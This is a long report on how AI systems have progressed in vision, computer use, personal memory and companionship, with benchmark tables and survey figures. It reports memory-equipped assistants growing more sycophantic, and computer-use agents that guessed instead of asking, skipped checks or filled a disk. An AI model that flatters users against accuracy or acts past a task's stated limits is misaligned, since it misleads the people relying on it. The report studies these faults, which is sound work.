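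Long reasoning can even make answers worse, because the model may build on a wrong description of the image. Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on an existing set of pictures that had each had an object removed. When the model reasoned step by step, it sometimes argued that the missing object was there, for example inferring a horse from a mounted police officer. In the ring-counting question, models listed coordinates for rings region by region, which looked like careful measurement, but their totals ranged from 16 to 171. Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 23 times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its low one, and its strict score on vision tasks fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. Some of that drop may be chance, because there were only 51 vision families.

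Claude Sonnet 5.5 is one exception. Its score on vision tasks rose from 35.9% to 55.7% with more reasoning, so it must have left some visual information unused at its low reasoning setting.

Looking at an image again helps a model more than reasoning longer about its first view. If a model can crop part of a picture and enlarge it, the encoder processes the crop separately and uses all its vectors for that part. Guo and colleagues tested models on 388 of their questions inside agent software that allows this. Two Claude models gained 16.5 and 20.5 points in Anthropic's Claude Code, while two OpenAI models gained 4.9 and 7.5 in Codex. Across all four, failures from missing a visual cue fell from 154 to 110. Failures from mistaking an overlap in the picture for real contact hardly changed, from 102 to 101, since enlarging a flat image doesn't add depth. Although a person can usually see the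 answer at a glance, the Claude agents typically took 57 to 72 steps per question.

### How fast image understanding is improving

The most useful evidence of how fast image understanding is improving comes from testing different models on the same tasks. The table compares an earlier and a later model on each test.

| Test and scoring | Earlier model | Later model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro, as run by Vals AI | GPT-4o (August 2024): 64.0% | Claude Fable 5.1: 90.6% |
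| BabyVision | Gemini 3 Pro: 49.7% | Kimi K2.6: 68.5% |
| HumanSightBench, all questions, best of three tries | GPT-5.6 Sol: 37.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 65.6% |
| HumanSightBench, counting, best of three tries | GPT-5.6 Sol: 10.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 27.5% |
| Humanity's First Exam, vision families, 16 out of 16 | Claude Fable 5.1: 30.5% | Claude Fable 5.2: 62.4% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Claude Opus 5: 30.5% | Claude Opus 5.5: 44.6% |

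The MMMU-Pro scores span about two years, and the other comparisons only months. The BabyVision score rose from 49.7% in January 2026 to 68.5% by June, closing more than 40% of the gap to adults. LLM Stats (2026) marks the later score as self-reported, and the test set-up may have been different. The questions and the method for producing similar ones have been public since January, so some of the gain may come from training on this type of puzzle. Kimi K2.6 solved only 42.2% of HumanSightBench, even with three tries at each question.

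GPT-6 Astra solved 22 more of the 131 counting questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, too large a difference to attribute to chance. But Astra is also a higher tier than Sol. OpenAI made a Sol version of GPT-6 too, and it scored 31.2% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.0%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 53.6%. Much of the jump on HumanSightBench may therefore come from moving up a tier rather than from a few months of progress within the same tier. This distinction doesn't affect what the best available system can do, but it matters for extrapolating the trend, because a company can't add a new top tier every few months.

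The two Claude Fable models make a cleaner comparison, since they belong to the same line and answered the same prompts, 79% of which Kelly and colleagues keep private. Fable 5.1 was already on Vals AI's list at the start of September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. From 5.1 to 5.2, the share of vision families on which the model was right every time roughly doubled. The margins of error are wide, about 12 or 13 points either way, but the two ranges don't overlap.

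Elementary visual mistakes are therefore quickly becoming rarer, but at different rates for different skills. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 90.2% on the exam's vision families under the strictest rule, which leaves little room to measure improvement in its successors. Counting has much further to go, although the 27.5% result may already be out of date because Su and colleagues didn't test GPT-6.2 Astra. On the same vision families, that model is far ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 73.9%.

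## Acting on what is seen and heard: screens, video and speech

"Computer use" is developers' term for operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent booking a trip on a website has to look at the screen again after each action, because every click changes it, whereas a model answering a question about a picture only has to look once. An assistant that runs errands needs computer use because many shops and offices can be reached only through a web form.

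### From screenshot to click

The scaffold takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the goal and a record of earlier steps. The model writes an action, such as typing a line of text or clicking 640 pixels from the left edge and 212 from the top. The scaffold carries out the action, waits for the software to respond and takes a new screenshot. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, the wait is three seconds and an agent gets up to 500 steps.

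Clicking on a screen requires more precise vision than describing it. A description can place a button "at the top right", but a click may have to land on an icon 20 pixels wide. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) quotes an analysis by the original OSWorld benchmark's creators of 550 failures by early agents. More than 75% involved inaccurate clicks, often after the agent had written a sound plan. Models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a screenshot, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%.

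If a single missed click made a task fail, an agent with 92.7% click accuracy would complete a 30-click task only about one time in ten (0.927³⁰ ≈ 0.10). Agents do much better than that, partly because the next screenshot usually reveals a miss. An agent that has opened the wrong menu can close it and try again. Misreading is harder to recover from. If an agent reads $1,430 on a receipt as $1,480 and types that into a form, the next screenshot will show $1,480 where the agent meant to put it. Nothing looks wrong, so the error carries over into the total and the email to the accountant.

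### OSWorld, from 15% to 90%

OSWorld has been the standard test of computer use. According to gentic.news, it has 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop, involving files, spreadsheets, settings and creative programs. After each task, a script checks the computer and records a pass or a fail. Epoch AI puts the median time for people at about 112 seconds per task, and people succeed at about 73% of the tasks.

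Claude scored 14.9% on computer use in 2024, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026). The best systems had reached a little over 40% when Epoch AI compared them with people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human score of 72.5% in early 2026. In June, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, listed it at 86.0% in August, behind Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%.

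These later scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 rebuild that fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks. The human score of 72.4% comes from the original paper, which used the unrepaired tasks. Agents have probably overtaken people on the test, but the size of their lead is unknown. Small differences between agents also mean little. Fable 5's 86.0% came from a single run, and with 369 tasks, chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

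### An hour and a half instead of two minutes

In its results table for GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, OpenAI replaced OSWorld-Verified with its successor, OSWorld 2.0. The new benchmark's 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim by following a guide in a PDF, matching emailed receipts to bank charges, and finding an employee number in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another AI model given only a few set facts.

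Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, which produce two very different scores. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent meets, while the strict score counts only fully completed tasks. An agent that files a claim with the right receipts but the wrong amount gets a high partial score and a strict score of zero.

| Agent | Tasks finished | Partial score | Tester and version |
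| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Benchmark's creators, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's creators, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, subset that works offline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading |

The Snorkel result is from Steel.dev, and Vellum reproduces Anthropic's. OpenAI notes that Anthropic changed both tasks and grading for Fable 5.1, so we can't tell from the table whether that model beats GPT-6 Astra, though Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* ranks the two in one column. Even if those changes account for some of the gain, scores are clearly rising, and the best strict score roughly doubled between June and September.

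Longer tasks explain most of Opus 4.8's fall from 83.5% on the old test to about 20% on the new one. Agents need about 30 steps for an old task, while Opus 4.8 averaged 190 on the new ones when it took one action at a time. If its rate of uncorrected errors per step had stayed the same, it would have finished about 32% of the new tasks. It finished 18.5% in that setting, so something besides length also made the new tasks harder.

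*OSWorld 2.0* traces the failures mostly to agents losing track of the task, and rarely to clicking errors. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes. One agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

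A high score doesn't always mean an agent is good at using a screen. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, direct connections to software and file operations, and relatively little to the mouse. This approach is sensible when the agent can edit a spreadsheet directly as a file, but it works less well when a rule appears only on the page where a person would have clicked.

OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Astra fills in forms and moves around web pages "often at superhuman speed", according to Fortune (2026). In OpenAI's simulations, the model took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's time is well under the human median, but the human figure is for finished work on the full set of tasks, and someone still has to find and fix whatever the agent missed. Computing is also expensive. Opus 4.8 used about $72 of it per task in June, or roughly $350 for each task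 it finished.

### Video and speech

An agent can't see what happens between screenshots. Six tasks in OSWorld 2.0 test this with screens that keep changing. On a booking page with a moving pop-up, for example, an agent can aim correctly and still click on empty space. Video and speech normally change continuously in this way.

Most tests of video understanding give a model a finished recording and a question, without requiring a response in real time. On Video-MME, whose clips run from under two minutes to about an hour, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for the shortest videos and 67.4% for those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. METR used these figures in 2025, when the public leaderboard had no newer leading models, so they are a poor guide to how well models perform in late 2026.

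METR's finding about video length should last longer. By extrapolating the decline in accuracy as videos get longer, METR estimated that Gemini 1.5 Pro would drop below 50% only on videos of more than 1,000 minutes. This figure is not a meaningful time horizon, because most questions depend on a few moments, however long the video is. It would give a 2024 model a horizon of almost 17 hours, when agents' horizons on software tasks were still in minutes. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions that marks which parts of each video matter, and found no clear link between the length of those parts and the model's success.

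The assistant in Zuckerberg's essay watches its user train and comments. To coach well, it would have to notice a bent back during the lift, speak before the next one and otherwise keep quiet. Tests that use finished recordings measure a different skill, answering questions about a session afterwards, so a good score on them is weak evidence that an assistant can coach during one.

Spoken conversation requires even tighter timing. Speakers typically leave a gap of about a fifth of a second between turns, while OSWorld 2.0 pauses for fifteen times as long after every action. People also interrupt, trail off and say "mm-hm" without wanting the other person to stop. A test that only transcribes a spoken question and marks the answer would miss all of this. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI showed reporters a video of someone in a chair directing a computer by voice, which Fortune called seamless, "albeit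 staged". None of the roughly 40 benchmark results in OpenAI's launch tables covers spoken conversation or video. OpenAI has therefore demonstrated that the model can control a computer by voice, but there is no success rate, and no earlier score from which to calculate how fast this ability is improving.

### Time horizons outside software

METR has tried to measure progress on the same scale as software, at least for screens. In July 2025 it took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people need for the tasks in each, and calculated the time horizons that would produce the published scores. Where it had only an overall percentage, it assumed a slope of 0.6, which is typical of its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce that percentage.

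Many of the human times were rough estimates. For OSWorld, METR divided the lengths of recorded demonstrations by 0.7236, the human success rate, to allow for failed attempts. Thomas Kwa timed himself on one set of school mathematics problems, and for a set of programming puzzles he relied on how long similar ones had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

By this method, the leading models' horizons in science questions, mathematics contests and programming were between about 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole reason, because the gap was about as large on WebArena, where agents can work from a web page's underlying text instead of a picture of it.

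A simplified version of the method gives a rough update. It treats every task in a test as having the median length, again with a slope of 0.6. Claude's score of 14.9% in 2024 then implies a horizon of 16 seconds, and Sonnet 4.6's 72.5% sixteen months later implies 6 minutes, or one doubling every three and a half months. As a check, Opus 4.8's scores on both versions of OSWorld imply horizons of 13 minutes on the short tasks and 20 on the long ones. Fable 5.1's 41.7% on the long tasks implies about 65 minutes. Recent models have a horizon of around 40 hours on METR's software tasks, so computer use would still be nearly 40 times behind, close to the lower end of the range METR gave for this gap in 2025.

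### Turning a gap into a delay

If two fields grow at the same rate, a gap in level is also a gap in time. When one horizon is g times shorter than another and both double every D months, the delay is

delay = D × log₂(g)

A field 50 times behind is log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings behind. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a lag of about 20 months. The formula makes large gaps look small, since doubling the gap to 100 times adds only 3.6 months, for a lag of about 24 months.

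Computer use has kept to this schedule so far. Five doublings in 18 months, from 2 minutes in March 2025 (a fiftieth of the roughly 100 minutes in software), would give 64 minutes in September 2026. The estimate for Fable 5.1 is 65 minutes. The close match must be partly luck, given the inputs, but it counts against the idea that agents had stalled at computer use.

Equal growth is an assumption, however, and other fields may improve more slowly. One reason is that developers can reset a practice website thousands of times a day for reinforcement learning, while a real conversation needs another person. If a field's horizon were 50 times shorter than software's and doubled only every seven months, it would take more than three years to reach software's current level, and software would have moved much further ahead by then. The delay could also shrink if companies put more effort into a neglected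 skill. METR's comparison included hardly any fields with short horizons, and METR said it didn't know whether such fields would catch up or stagnate. It also suspected that people tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make progress look faster than it is across the economy.

### When longer work is hardly harder

The conversion also works only if longer tasks are harder, and in some kinds of work they are barely harder. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on more than 12,000 examples of text-based work, drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks. Workers with relevant experience judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The models succeeded 60% of the time, and making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points.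 When the researchers fitted METR's software data, the slope was four times as steep, so the same increase in length would lower a 60% success rate to 34%.

Doubling times are misleading when the curve is this flat. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure. That is nearly a fiftyfold increase over 15 months, but success on 90-minute tasks rose only from 60% to just over 70% in that time, and failure rates took more than two years to halve. The team therefore prefers to measure speed by the change in success rates. In their data, a fiftyfold gap in task length corresponds to a difference of about ten percentage points in success rate, so calling a field "50 times behind" would exaggerate a modest difference.

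The study's design may explain part of the flatness. Models had to answer in at most 700 words, with all the information supplied and no files to open. A 700-word answer seems unlikely to replace several days of engineering, so the workers may have judged some long tasks in a condensed form. Mertens and colleagues checked whether errors in the task times could explain the difference from METR. They concluded that the times would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5, which is implausible. Nguyen and Fithian cite the study as another case, besides video, where the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of AI success.

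Among systems that act in the physical world, METR measured the rate of progress of one, Tesla's self-driving software. It multiplied the average driving time between human interventions by ln 2, so a car that averages an hour between interventions has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. By July 2025 this horizon was doubling roughly every 20 months. At that rate, closing a fiftyfold gap with a more advanced field would take more than nine years, even if that field made no further progress. The data came from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR also thought that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary figures, was probably far ahead of Tesla.

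## Personalised assistants: what a system can learn about one user

An agent that can operate a booking website still has to find out what its user wants from it. A system is personalised if information about a user changes its behaviour towards that user, so the way to check is to send it the same request with and without the information and compare the answers. A language model in effect computes

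p_θ(y | x, m)

which is the probability of each possible answer y, given a request x, some text m about the user, and the model's weights θ (the connection strengths that training adjusts). The definition leaves open whether the change is any good. An assistant that works coffee shops into every answer for a coffee drinker is personalised too.

Developers can personalise an assistant by giving the model information about the user along with each request. This information can come from instructions the user writes, notes the system stores, or a search of the user's past conversations, emails and files. Developers can also change the model's weights, but this requires training the model further on one person's data.

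### A dinner guest with an allergy

Suppose that in March a woman looking for a restaurant tells her assistant that her friend Priya is allergic to sesame. In November she asks it to plan a dinner for Priya and two other guests.

The simplest method is a settings box where she writes what the assistant should always take into account. The software copies her text into every new conversation, so an allergy she listed there will be in the prompt in November. But she has to think to list it, and she is more likely to use the box for her job and her preferred tone than for her friends' medical details.

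With stored notes, a model processes the conversation, picks out what seems worth keeping and writes a sentence or two, which the software adds to later prompts. This can fail because the model has to guess in March what will matter in November. A chat about restaurants may leave only a note that she likes Lebanese food. Privacy rules can also keep the friend's allergy out of the notes. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as the user's health, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) described steering ChatGPT away from storing health details unless the user asks. Neither document makes clear whether a friend's allergy counts.

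A search system stores the March conversation unchanged and looks for it in November. The software cuts old chats or emails into passages, and a neural network turns each one into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the request arrives, the model writes a query, the software turns that into a vector too, and the closest passages go into the prompt. This can fail if the model never searches, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* confirms that ChatGPT doesn't search the user's history for every response. It can also fail if the query is "dinner with Priya" and the March message said only "my flatmate can't have tahini", because passages about a dozen other dinners would match better.

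Training on Priya's conversations would adjust the model's weights to make similar text more likely. That suits patterns that recur in thousands of messages, such as the way she phrases an email, but her sesame allergy appears in only one. A single example may barely change the model, and repeating it many times could make the model mention sesame where it isn't relevant. If a doctor later ruled out the allergy, there would be no sentence in the weights to delete. The company would also need separate weights, or at least a small add-on to the shared ones, for every user.

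A model can suggest hummus, which contains sesame paste, even when the user's sesame allergy is in the prompt. If a system stores the allergy 90% of the time, finds it 90% of the time and applies it correctly 90% of the time, it handles the allergy correctly in only 73% of cases (0.9³). OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns that ChatGPT doesn't keep every detail of past chats, and advises users to save anything it should always take into account. That is good advice for an allergy, but it makes the user responsible for ensuring that the fact is saved.

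### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, mostly stored what users told it to remember. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let the paid versions draw on all past conversations, and a lighter version for free users followed in June. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the background process behind this, in which a model reviews many chats and rewrites what the system stores about the user. In June 2026, a new version replaced the old list of notes for paying users in the US, with other users to follow. It can update "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. OpenAI had to cut the computing power needed about fivefold before it could offer this to free users.

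In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude search past chats, and a month later it added memory for business customers, then for individual subscribers, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. Free users got memory on 2 March 2026, along with a way to copy their history from a rival chatbot, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reports. Claude's memory began as a summary that the system rewrote every 24 hours. For most users it is now a set of notes by topic, which Claude updates during the conversation.

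Google began personalising Gemini with data from people's existing Google accounts. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* announced in January 2026 that paying US users could connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to the Gemini app. In the launch example, a man buying tyres asks for his licence plate number, and Gemini reads it from one of his photos. The Keyword (2026) reported that free users in the US got the feature less than two months later.

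Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, explains that Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens at once, and that a user's emails and photos often exceed this "by orders of magnitude". Gemini therefore has to search the archive instead of reading it all. If the archive is 100 times larger than this limit, Gemini has to answer from 1% of it.

The companies have also tried assistants that start the conversation. On 25 September 2025, OpenAI launched Pulse, a daily briefing for its top-tier subscribers based on their chats and, if they agreed, their calendar (*Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). About nine months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* announced that Pulse would be retired in favour of tasks that users schedule themselves. Since 25 August 2026, those tasks have also been able to respond to events such as a new Gmail message, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.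 Google announced a similar morning briefing, Daily Brief, in May 2026. A briefing needs better judgement than an answer does, because the assistant has no request showing what the user cares about that day.

Neither Google, OpenAI nor Anthropic describes retraining a model's weights for each user. Google comes closest to ruling it out, saying that it trains Gemini to find a licence plate number when someone asks for one, not to learn the number itself. OpenAI and Anthropic describe personalising their assistants through notes and searches. OpenAI may also train its models on personal chats unless the user opts out, but that training changes the model that all users share.

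### How researchers test memory

LongMemEval is a common starting point. *MemOnce* (2026), a paper on a new memory system, describes it as 500 questions, each with about 115,000 tokens of dated conversations. Some questions ask for a fact from one session, and others require combining several sessions, working out when something happened or noticing that a fact has changed. The rest can't be answered from the history, and the system should decline to answer them.

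A model with a million-token window can reread all 115,000 tokens for every question, so it can take this test without any memory system. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) warns against confusing memory with long context, which is only the amount of text a model can process at once.

Recalling a fact is also different from using it. LaMP, an older benchmark, gives a model things a person has written and asks it, for example, to predict how many stars that person gave in a new review. The correct answer is what the person actually did. PersonaMem uses simulated chat histories and four-option questions. Its largest version has 500 questions on histories of about a million tokens. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) notes that some PersonaMem questions ask for a new idea that would suit the user, which a model can't find by searching old chats.

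*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to real behaviour because its 200 user profiles come from more than a million anonymised actions on Meta's social networks. Nearly 64% of those actions are just scrolling past something. Each history averages about 400,000 tokens across six services, including a chatbot and a calendar. *PersonaMem-v3* accepts a lasting preference on implicit evidence alone, such as watching a video to the end, only when about 100 actions support it. That threshold is sensible for a taste in videos, but a system that applied it to dinner guests would discard a guest's allergy for lack of evidence.

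Jiang and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, found that current agents handle only a limited part of the benchmark. Reordering a feed to suit the user and acting without being asked were especially hard.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on where assistants fail. Its test has 20 simulated users with 25 sessions each, in apps for purposes such as travel, food and finance. Early on, a user states a preference or explains how she wants something done. Later requests don't repeat this information. Of the 360 tasks that involve acting, 303 require both a personal fact and a procedure.

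| What the agent had to go on | Tasks in apps | Files produced | Questions about the past |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The correct notes | 83.9% | 77.4% | 99.3% |
| The history in a long prompt | 21.5% | 30.3% | 30.7% |
| Claude Code's own notes | 22.4% | 22.6% | 15.7% |

Across all 500 sessions, the agent succeeded 86% of the time with the correct notes and 21% with the notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept for itself. So most failures came from memory, not from an inability to do the task. Nearly every session depends on something the user said earlier, so the 21% figure doesn't show how often assistants succeed at everyday requests.

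Qin and colleagues also trained a model specifically to keep notes. During training, they scored its notes against the correct ones, both on what it wrote and on where it filed each fact. Success rose to 41% on users and apps that it hadn't trained on. That is twice Claude Code's result but less than half the success rate with the correct notes. As histories grew, the share of failures that involved links between notes rose from 60% in early sessions to 73% in late ones. For example, an agent might have one note on Priya's allergy and another on how to order groceries, and fail to connect them.

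### Outdated, irrelevant and flattering answers

The more a system stores about its user, the more it can get wrong. Google acknowledged several possible mistakes in its January paper. Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left, or recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the next day. In both cases the records are accurate but incomplete. Gemini can also mistake someone else's tastes for the user's, for example by recommending concerts to a man who bought heavy metal tickets for his brother. It doesn't always apply corrections either, so a user who says he doesn't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

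A stored fact can be true and still not belong in the answer. Venkatachary gives the example of a coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary of coffee shops. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for such over-personalisation and found it to be generally severe in agents with memory, and worse with more sophisticated memory systems. Part of this may be due to the test's prompt, which tells the model to use the stored details, where relevant, to make its replies "personalized and engaging". In PersonaMem-v3, adding a memory module increased over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others, so better recall alone won't fix the problem.

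*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes showing users several versions of a reply that use their personal details in different ways, and learning from their choices. This is a reasonable way to find out when users welcome personalisation, but it could worsen assistants' tendency to agree with users too readily, because people may also choose the version that agrees with them.

Researchers call that fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user even when that makes the answer less accurate. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used a memory system with models that had the earlier chats in their prompt. Across three memory systems and five models, the memory systems made sycophancy worse, and much of the increase came from the step that turns conversations into notes. One plausible reason is that a note keeps the user's opinion and drops the discussion around it. If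 the woman once said that toasted sesame was probably fine for Priya, and the assistant explained that it wasn't, a note that she "considers toasted sesame safe" would be accurate but dangerous because it leaves out the correction. The paper's two remedies reduced the problem without lowering scores on other tests, so it doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of using memory.

Users may also want to delete what a system has stored about them, which takes more effort than they might expect. Deleting a conversation with Claude doesn't delete the notes made from it. To remove a fact from ChatGPT's memory, a user has to delete the saved note, the chat it came from and any file or email that repeats it.

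### Are good notes the same as learning on the job?

In an essay on AI timelines, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that no amount of note-taking will turn a model into a good employee. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the models five out of ten at such jobs. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and adjusting, but the models did not improve with practice. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and having the next student play from written notes on what went wrong.

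The comparison works because some skills are hard to put into words. A user can describe an allergy in a sentence or a grocery routine in a paragraph, but an editor may not be able to explain why one clip will hold an audience and another won't. Summaries can also omit things that someone did put into words. Patel describes Claude Code undoing an improvement they had worked out together, because the session summary had left out the reason for it.

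Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, replied that such limits exist only for people who don't use the tools fully. That is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's 21%, which didn't depend on Patel's technique. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more careful answer in a comment under the essay. He argues that people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same for a model. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he sees these as differences of degree that are shrinking. He also thinks that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's transcripts, and that nobody has made this into an easy-to-use product.

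Greenblatt considers it very plausible that better learning will come mainly from models' existing ability to use the text they are given. Patel's experience gives this some support. When he wrote essays with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. A system that saved these corrections and included them in the next prompt might preserve much of the gain.

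The 86% success rate with correct notes, achieved without changing the agent's weights, is the best evidence that text can be enough for an agent to follow a user's preferences and procedures. But Qin and colleagues built those tasks around things that fit in a note, so their benchmark can't show whether an agent could learn an editor's judgement from notes. They also supplied the correct notes themselves.

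Long context alone has given disappointing results. With the history in a long prompt, the same agent succeeded in only about 27% of sessions. In Epoch AI's design test, Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the house style and still produced a cluttered chart. Jiang and colleagues found that agents that repeatedly compress a long history lose material from the middle.

For facts and routines, better notes look sufficient in principle, and the hard part is writing and finding them. For tacit skill, the limited evidence so far tends to support Patel's view. A direct test would keep the model fixed and compare its work for one person in the first month and the sixth. Everyday use can't settle the question because companies replace the underlying model every few months, so an assistant that seems to have got to know its user may only be running a newer model.

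### Why there is no doubling time for personalisation

Progress in personalisation cannot currently be expressed as a rate comparable to METR's doubling time. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's internal testing of ChatGPT's memory, and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reported the scores.

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 system | 2026 system | Change in error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
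| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% | down 46% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% | down 36% |
| Staying correct as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% | down 48% |

The two systems came out about 14 months apart. If errors kept falling at that pace, they would halve every 15 to 22 months. That is real progress, but each trend line has only two points, and OpenAI hasn't published the questions. A harder set of questions could give quite a different halving time. Without a human baseline, it is also unclear whether 71% on preferences is a poor score.

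Benchmark histories have grown from 115,000 tokens in LongMemEval to a million in the largest PersonaMem, but those lengths reflect what the designers chose to test, not how much history a system can handle. That amount could be a more useful unit because it has no upper limit. To measure it as METR measures its horizon, someone would have to find the length of history at which each system's success falls to 50%, using questions of equal difficulty. The result would measure only recall, so it would rise if a system got better at finding personal details, even if the system also got worse at leaving them out.

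A closer counterpart to METR's measure would be the time a human assistant needs with a user to serve them as well as the AI system does. Patel's benchmark for learning on the job already has this form. It is an AI video editor that after six months understands a channel as deeply as a person would, and he now expects it sooner than he first forecast. To measure systems this way, researchers would have to hire assistants, give them weeks or months with real users and their private messages, and repeat the comparison for each new system.

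## AI companions: how many people use them and what for

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Replika and Character.AI are designed for this and offer virtual friends and characters to talk to, but ChatGPT also becomes a companion when somebody treats it as a friend. An assistant may start to feel like company after learning a user's habits over many months.

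Memory alone doesn't make an assistant a companion. If an equally good system with all the same notes replaced it overnight, someone who uses it to book trips would hardly care, but someone who tells it about her day every evening might feel she had lost a friend.

Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion depends on how someone uses it. OpenAI built ChatGPT for general use, and a man who asks it for comfort once, after a bad day at work, doesn't have a companion, but he does if he goes back every night for months because he wants its company. The change can be gradual. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that longer coaching and counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, though people hadn't started them for that reason.

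A role-play character without memory doesn't remember a returning user, so only the user can carry a relationship from one session to the next. The character fits the definition of a companion if the user keeps returning to it for company, but it is closer to a game if she wants to act out a detective story. A warm voice alone doesn't make an assistant a companion, since people can listen to it read out the weather without wanting to confide in it.

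Researchers draw these lines in different places, which helps to explain why their estimates of companion use run from under 1% to 72%.

### From 72% of teenagers to 4% of adults

The highest figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), which reports a survey of 1,060 US teenagers by Common Sense Media. This nonprofit studies children's use of technology and recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. In spring 2025, 72% of the teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one every day. Common Sense Media asked the teenagers how often they interacted with companions, which it described as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with". It told them to ignore homework helpers but to count ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as a companion.

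Michael Robb told Education Week (2025) that the percentage was so high he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with models such as ChatGPT, though he still thought many were using companions. The teenagers' other answers suggest that few had a relationship in mind. Asked how they used or viewed companions, 46% chose "a tool or program", 9% a friend or best friend, and 8% romantic or flirtatious interactions. A third chose at least one social use, but the most common of these was practising conversation.

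Survey results are more consistent when the questions are about a particular activity. In the Common Sense survey, 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support. A few months later, in a Pew Research Center survey, McClain, Anderson and colleagues found that 12% of US teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

A much smaller share of adults report using chatbots for companionship. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 8% of chatbot users, or 4% of all US adults, said they ever used chatbots "for companionship". For "emotional support or advice", the shares were 20% of users and 10% of adults. Only 3% of adults used Character.ai. Young adults are more likely to turn to chatbots for support, and one in five of those under 30 say they do, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get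 emotional support* (2026).

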